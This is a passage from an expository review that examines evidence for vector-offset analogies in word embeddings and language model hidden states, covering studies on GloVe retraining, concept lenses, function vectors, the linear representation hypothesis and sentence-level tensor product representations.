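Finally, Liu and colleagues changed GloVe itself. They collected 4,422 word pairs, partly with the help of a language model, and combined pairs with the same relation into 123,454 analogies. They trained one transformation of all the word vectors to move b + a* − a closer to b*. To avoid testing on memorised examples, they first removed any word pair that appeared in the main study's analogies. The table shows the percentage of times the parallelogram rule ranked an answer first or in the top ten.

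| Answers | First, before | First, after | Top ten, before | Top ten, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's | 4.8 | 9.8 | 22.4 | 29.9 |
| Models' | 6.3 | 13.0 | 27.3 | 38.0 |

The first-place figures may be low partly because the question words were left in the ranking. Liu and colleagues describe ranking the whole vocabulary and do not mention excluding any words. If they excluded none, the third word of the question would often come first, so the top-ten figures are probably more informative.

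The correlation between people's ratings and the closeness of an answer to b + a* − a also rose, from 0.16 to 0.24. Liu and colleagues regard the retraining as their strongest evidence that people's judgements follow the geometry of relations rather than a peculiarity of GloVe. It suggests that vectors with better parallelograms match human judgements better. But the training pairs came from the same catalogue of relations as most of the test questions, and the paper's main text includes no control trained on shuffled pairs. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what kind of word each relation requires, as LRCos does.

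The retrained vectors are also weak evidence of how vectors learned from text are arranged, because the retraining created the parallelograms. Even after retraining, the parallelogram rule failed to rank people's answers first about nine times in ten, and ranking words by similarity to the third word still gave those answers a better average rank (17,800 against 39,269).

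## Vector arithmetic inside language models

Word2vec and GloVe give each word one vector, but a language model, which predicts how a text continues, has many vectors for the same word. It starts from a fixed vector for each token (a word or word fragment), the kind that Fournier and colleagues scored for BERT and GPT-2. A stack of layers then changes these vectors. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens, a feed-forward network transforms the result, and both add their output to the vector. Researchers call the vector at any point in this stack a hidden state. The hidden state for *king* changes after every layer, and it also differs between a text about Denmark and a text about chess.

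Testing king − man + woman in a language model requires choosing a layer and a context. As in earlier tests, the result also depends on which words are allowed as answers and whether those include the words in the question. Studies differ so much on these choices that their accuracies are not directly comparable.

### Words without a context

The simplest choice is to give the model a single word without context. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) did this with the words of BATS in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. They used the hidden state after the last layer, averaged over tokens if the model had split the word. The candidate answers were about 80,000 words from the dictionary database WordNet. Only about 50,000 of these had word2vec vectors, and only about 60,000 had GloVe vectors. The researchers excluded the question words. The table gives accuracy in per cent for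 ten of their thirteen models.

| Model | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-002 (OpenAI, embedding model) | 41.2 | 44.7 | 37.5 |
| Gecko (Google, embedding model) | 39.8 | 45.8 | 53.4 |
| GloVe | 34.8 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| word2vec | 32.3 | 38.6 | 46.1 |
| SBERT (small sentence encoder) | 24.3 | 26.1 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 14.5 | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| OLMo | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
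| Mistral | 4.9 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| OpenELM-3B | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that large language models do better on analogies than older models. The table supports this only for ADA-002 and Gecko, two models built to turn text into vectors for comparison. The five models that generate text all score below word2vec with every method.

The choice of layer probably explains much of this. The last hidden state of a model that generates text is used to predict the next token, and the token that follows *Athens* on its own may have little to do with Greece. Mahajan and colleagues also found that random pairs of words have higher cosines in OpenELM, LLaMA and ADA-002 than in the older models. But these higher cosines can't be the main cause of the low scores, because ADA-002 has the highest 3CosAdd score of all.

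Differences between groups of relations resemble those in older word vectors. Except for OpenELM, the models agreed fairly well on how similar two words are when one is a form of the other, and much less when the words are related by meaning. Because the researchers excluded the question words from the possible answers, the scores are not evidence that the correct answer is the word nearest to the computed vector. They do support the claim that the answer can be recovered from the vectors, most clearly for Gecko, where LRCos finds over half the answers.

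### Filtering a hidden state

A hidden state for *Athens* encodes which city it is, but also its capital letter, its spelling and what might come next. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suspected that this irrelevant information interferes with the arithmetic, much as the rock band Queen does for *queen*. They tested this on Llama-2-7b, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries.

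Feucht and colleagues built their filter from the model's own attention heads. Some heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and others copy its exact tokens. In each head, a fixed matrix, the product of two of the head's weight tables, extracts the information that the head adds to a hidden state. The researchers summed the matrices of the 80 heads that are best at copying meaning and called the result a concept lens. They made a token lens the same way from the 80 heads that are best at copying tokens.

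1. Put the same phrase before every word of a relation, such as "She travelled to" for capitals and countries.
2. Take the hidden state of the word's last token after a chosen layer.
3. Multiply it by one of the lenses.
4. Compute Athens − Greece + China and check whether *Beijing* is the nearest of all the words in that relation's list.

Accuracy was 80 per cent with the concept lens and 47 per cent with the raw hidden states. For capitals, the filtered arithmetic did as well as the model itself when given five solved examples before the question. The concept lens worked best for relations of meaning, such as capitals and family words. The token lens worked best for most changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but plural verbs worked only with the token lens. Summing the matrices of all the heads usually did worse, but it did at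 least as well for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. The arithmetic failed for opposites, as expected, because their pairs are reversible, like synonyms.

The candidate lists are short. The common capitals have 23 pairs, so there are only 46 possible answers, and a distractor such as Mosul is unlikely to appear. However, the list still includes the question words, and one of them, b, was usually the top answer when Linzen allowed all words as answers. The hard part of the test is getting an answer other than b, and in this space the arithmetic mostly does so.

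The score also limits how far apart the offsets can be, though the paper does not state this. If nearness means straight-line distance, the 60-degree condition applies here too, so both questions made from two word pairs can succeed only if the pairs' offsets are less than 60 degrees apart. If a fifth of all questions fail, at most two-fifths of the combinations of two pairs include a failure, so at least three-fifths must have offsets within 60 degrees of each other. In word2vec, by comparison, two typical inflection offsets are 73 degrees apart.

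Among word relations, this is the best support for the nearest-word claim, but it holds only in a filtered space, for some relations and with few candidates. The researchers did not test shuffled pairs, so the shared direction could mostly be the general difference between capitals and countries. For present participles (*look : looking*), accuracy was lower than they expected, and the wrong answers were often words from the question.

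### A vector that turns countries into capitals

A language model may not itself do the arithmetic that researchers can do on its hidden states. In an earlier study, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for additions in the model's own processing. They worked mainly with GPT2-Medium, a small model with 24 layers. After every layer, they applied the model's last step, which turns a hidden state into a prediction, to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

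In one example, Merullo and colleagues gave a model the capital of Somalia and asked it for the capital of Poland. The leading prediction was *Poland* from layer 15 to layer 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19 on. The switch happened when the feed-forward network of layer 19 added its output to the hidden state. The researchers suspected that this output was a general "capital of" vector, which would also turn *China* into *Beijing*.

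To test this, they used strings of three random words followed by a country, such as "table mug free China", repeated so that the model would predict the country next. These strings don't mention capitals. They then replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Poland example. They did the same with vectors for capitalising a word (*silver* to *Silver*) and for putting a verb into the past tense.

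The right answer became GPT2-Medium's top prediction 21.3 per cent of the time for capitals, 53.5 per cent for capitalisation and 7.8 per cent for past tenses, with no word in the vocabulary excluded. On average, the right capital rose from about tenth place to third. The most common failure, seen for 37 per cent of the countries, was that the vector had no real effect. The model then usually still predicted the country itself, so its arithmetic has the same main weakness as arithmetic on word2vec vectors.

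Subtracting the capitalisation vector has the opposite effect to adding it. Removing the feed-forward networks from the top third of the model reduced accuracy on a task that requires capitalised answers from 41 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Adding the vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5 per cent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 0.

These results support a limited form of the nearest-word claim, in which one constant step leads to the right answer for some words of some relations. They also show that the model itself uses such steps, which is a stronger finding than showing that a researcher can use them. But the intervention affects six layers, with attention heads still operating between them, so it is not a single addition. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers by hand for this one model. In the larger GPT-J, the capitalisation vector worked well and the other two had weaker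 effects. The researchers found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, and only when the model had to recall the answer. When the answer was already in the prompt, the model did not need most of its feed-forward networks.

The theory in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) fits the experiment. Its simplified transformer extracts a vector for the task, and adding this vector to any word that belongs to the task gives the right answer.

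### Which angle counts

The studies so far measured nearness in the usual way. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, questioned whether ordinary angles mean anything in a language model. They studied pairs of tokens that differ in one concept, such as *king* and *queen*, and looked at the vectors the model uses to make predictions. For each token y in its vocabulary, the model has an output vector g_y. With h as the last hidden state, the probability that y comes next is

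p(y) = exp(h · g_y) / (sum of exp(h · g_z) over all tokens z).

A language model's predictions depend only on the dot products of its hidden states with its output vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying all the output vectors by any invertible matrix, and all the hidden states by the inverse of its transpose, therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. But the angles between output vectors can change. Suppose two offsets are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Dividing the second entry of every output vector by 10 and multiplying the second entry of every hidden state by 10 doesn't affect the predictions, but the offsets become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98.

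Exactly parallel offsets stay parallel under any such change, so perfect regularity doesn't depend on which version of the model is measured, but a cosine of 0.3 does. Word2vec's training also depends only on dot products, so in principle its vectors can be changed in the same way. The modest cosines that Fournier and colleagues measured may therefore partly reflect how training happened to arrange the vectors.

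Park and his co-authors' remedy was a different inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that replaces the ordinary dot product and so redefines angles. They call it causal because it makes two concepts perpendicular if each can change without the other, as gender and language can. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes three senses in which they say a concept can be linear, and this inner product unifies them. In the first, all pairs for a concept share a subspace, which is close to the parallel-offset claim. In the second, a linear classifier can read the concept from a hidden state, which is close to the recoverability claim. In the third, adding a vector to a hidden state changes the concept in the output. This is close to a weak form of the nearest-word claim, since the added vector only has to make *queen* more likely relative to *king*, not bring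 *queen* to the top of the vocabulary.

The approach covers less than word analogies do. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), it needs concepts with two values and pairs that differ in a single token, which excludes concepts such as truthfulness. A pair can also differ in several concepts at once, the same problem that *brother : sister* and *husband : wife* cause in the analogy test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in the sets of vectors they treat as equivalent.

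### Why training might align the offsets

Ordinary angles carry some meaning in practice, even though the training objective does not fix them. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tried to explain this with a model that treats each token as a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open.

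Their first result resembles the ratio condition of Pennington and colleagues. It assumes that, in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of the male word against the female word do not depend on the other concepts. The gender offsets of the output vectors are then parallel, apart from directions that belong to contexts where gender is settled. Real text often breaks this assumption, since the odds are different for a plumber than for a nurse.

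The second result does not need it. In a context that settles gender as female, *king* should be far less likely than *queen*, and *man* far less likely than *woman*. The offset for every gender pair therefore has to separate the female contexts from the male ones. If the hidden states stay fixed, gradient descent, the usual training method, drives all the offsets towards the same direction, the one that separates the two groups with the widest margin. In the limit of endless training, the cosine between any two offsets is 1. Kennedy and colleagues deliberately computed this kind of solution with SVMCos.

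The proof uses a simplified objective as well as fixed hidden states, and trained networks do not reach its limit. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, followed the cosine between two offsets of one concept while they trained an image network. It rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. They then solved a small linear network exactly for two concepts, shape and colour. What holds the cosine down is the interaction between the concepts, the part of the data that depends on the combination of shape and colour. With ν for the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of the concept itself, the cosine after long training is

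α = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out)),

where ν_in describes the inputs and ν_out the answers that the network has to learn.

The interaction is the product column in the two-attribute language of Korchinski and colleagues. There, the man–woman and king–queen offsets point the same way on the female axis and opposite ways on the product axis, and their cosine is 0.22. The female column has a strength of 0.36 (0.6 squared) and the product column 0.23, so ν is 0.23/0.36 = 0.64. A network whose inputs and answers both had this ν would end with a cosine of (1 − 0.64)/(1 + 0.64) = 0.22, the same value. If either the inputs or the answers had no interaction, the cosine would end at 1. Weakly aligned offsets can therefore be the expected result of successful training, even without noise.

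Yang and colleagues also relate the cosine, α, to how well a classifier transfers. Suppose a classifier learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes and is then applied to blue ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, its error is Φ(−mα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m measures how well separated the blue shapes are. With m = 2, the error is about 2 per cent when α is 1, 27 per cent when α is 0.3 and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, when α is 0. A method can therefore still transfer what it learned from some words to others when the cosine is far too small for the nearest-word claim.

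### When the alignment appears

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied how a small one-layer language model learns analogies from scratch. They invented 20 entities in two groups of ten and labelled the links within the first group at random. The second group had the same links between its own entities, so each entity had a counterpart in the other group, as the sun in the solar system corresponds to the nucleus in an atom. A special token f meant "the counterpart of". The model learned from the links and most of the counterparts, then had to predict the rest, choosing from its full vocabulary of about 10,000 tokens.

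The model first memorised the facts, then learned to chain two links together, and only later solved the analogies. Three measurements accompanied the last step. The distances between counterparts shrank well before the analogy answers improved. Token f also began to draw more information from the entity before it. At the same time as the answers improved, the vector of f became more parallel to the offset from the entity to its counterpart. The model was therefore computing approximately

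counterpart ≈ entity + f.

The relation had become one vector, as Mikolov and colleagues had claimed for word2vec. The last measurement is the relevant one for offsets. The shrinking distance reflects similarity within pairs, and two groups could have perfectly constant offsets without being close together. The distance also depends on the length of the vectors, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge.

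The model never learned to complete analogies with only 100 kinds of link, and with 1,000 it sometimes learned to and then lost the ability. A moderate penalty on large weights helped, but a strong one stopped the model from completing analogies, though it could still chain links. Larger models were not reliably better, but adjusting the learning rate made the deeper ones succeed. With ten counterparts and the default of holding back a tenth, each run would have had only one analogy to predict.

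The researchers found similar signs in Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, when they put a puzzle of the same form, written in arbitrary symbols, into the prompt. Counterparts moved closer together in the later layers, where the probability of the right answer also rose. The researchers describe much of their evidence as correlational, and for Gemma 2 they again mainly measured distance rather than direction. The results from the small model therefore support the nearest-word claim for one invented relation that has its own token. The Gemma 2 result is compatible with that claim but is much weaker evidence for it.

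### Sequences and sentences

The arithmetic works best when the vectors stand for whole sequences and sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, each from 0 to 19. The network has to squeeze the sequence into one hidden state, and they did arithmetic on these states. Shortened to three numbers, a typical question is

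⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩.

The right sequence came first in 99.2 per cent of cases. Zhang and McCoy kept the question's own sequences among the candidates, so the score was not inflated by excluding them. But they ranked the answer only among sequences that appeared in the test questions, at most about 4,000 for each network, out of 64 million possible ones. The hardest sequences to distinguish from the right one are the 114 that differ from it in a single number, and nearly all of them were missing from the candidates.

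Their test with sentences closes that gap. It uses all 29,645 sentences of the form "the doctor will see the lawyer" that can be made from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. A typical question takes "the doctor will see the patient", subtracts "the doctor will help the student" and adds "the lawyer will help the student". The result should be nearer to "the lawyer will see the patient" than to any other sentence in the set. They ran 44,468 such questions on three embedding models and three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). For the language models, they used the hidden state of the full stop after the last layer, because it tends to summarise the sentence before it.

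In the embedding model ModernBERT, the offsets between analogous sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. For word2vec vectors on the BATS relations, the averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.3.

Zhang and McCoy explain the regularity with an idea from the 1990s, the tensor product representation. The hidden state is a sum with one term for each position, and each term combines a vector for the position (the role) with a vector for the item there (the filler). In the simplest version, each position has its own block of entries in the hidden state, which holds the vector for the number in that position. Subtracting the hidden state for ⟨2 1 7⟩ from the one for ⟨2 5 7⟩ leaves zeros everywhere except in the second block, which holds the vector for 5 minus the vector for 1. Subtracting the hidden state for ⟨3 1 0⟩ from the one for ⟨3 5 0⟩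 gives the same result. Real networks mix the blocks, but if the mixing is linear, the unchanged parts still cancel.

To test the explanation, they trained a small program to build hidden states from such sums. When the program's states replaced those of the recurrent networks, the networks still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time. The sums accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation between sentences in the embedding models but only 64 to 74 per cent in the language models, so the cancellation is less complete in the language models. The program also predicted offsets without being given two of the three vectors in a question, and these solved the analogies at least as well as the real offsets. In a further test, the program's training data never included certain nouns as subjects or certain others as objects. It still reconstructed the embedding models' vectors for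 sentences with those nouns in the missing roles almost as well as for familiar sentences.

There is good evidence for parallel offsets in sentences of this kind, even without excluding the question sentences from the candidate answers. But the questions are unusually favourable, since the two halves of each one differ by the same word in the same place. *King* and *man* have no separate slot for gender where a writer could substitute another word. Each word's vector reflects everything the text associates with it, and subtraction removes only what the two words have in common.
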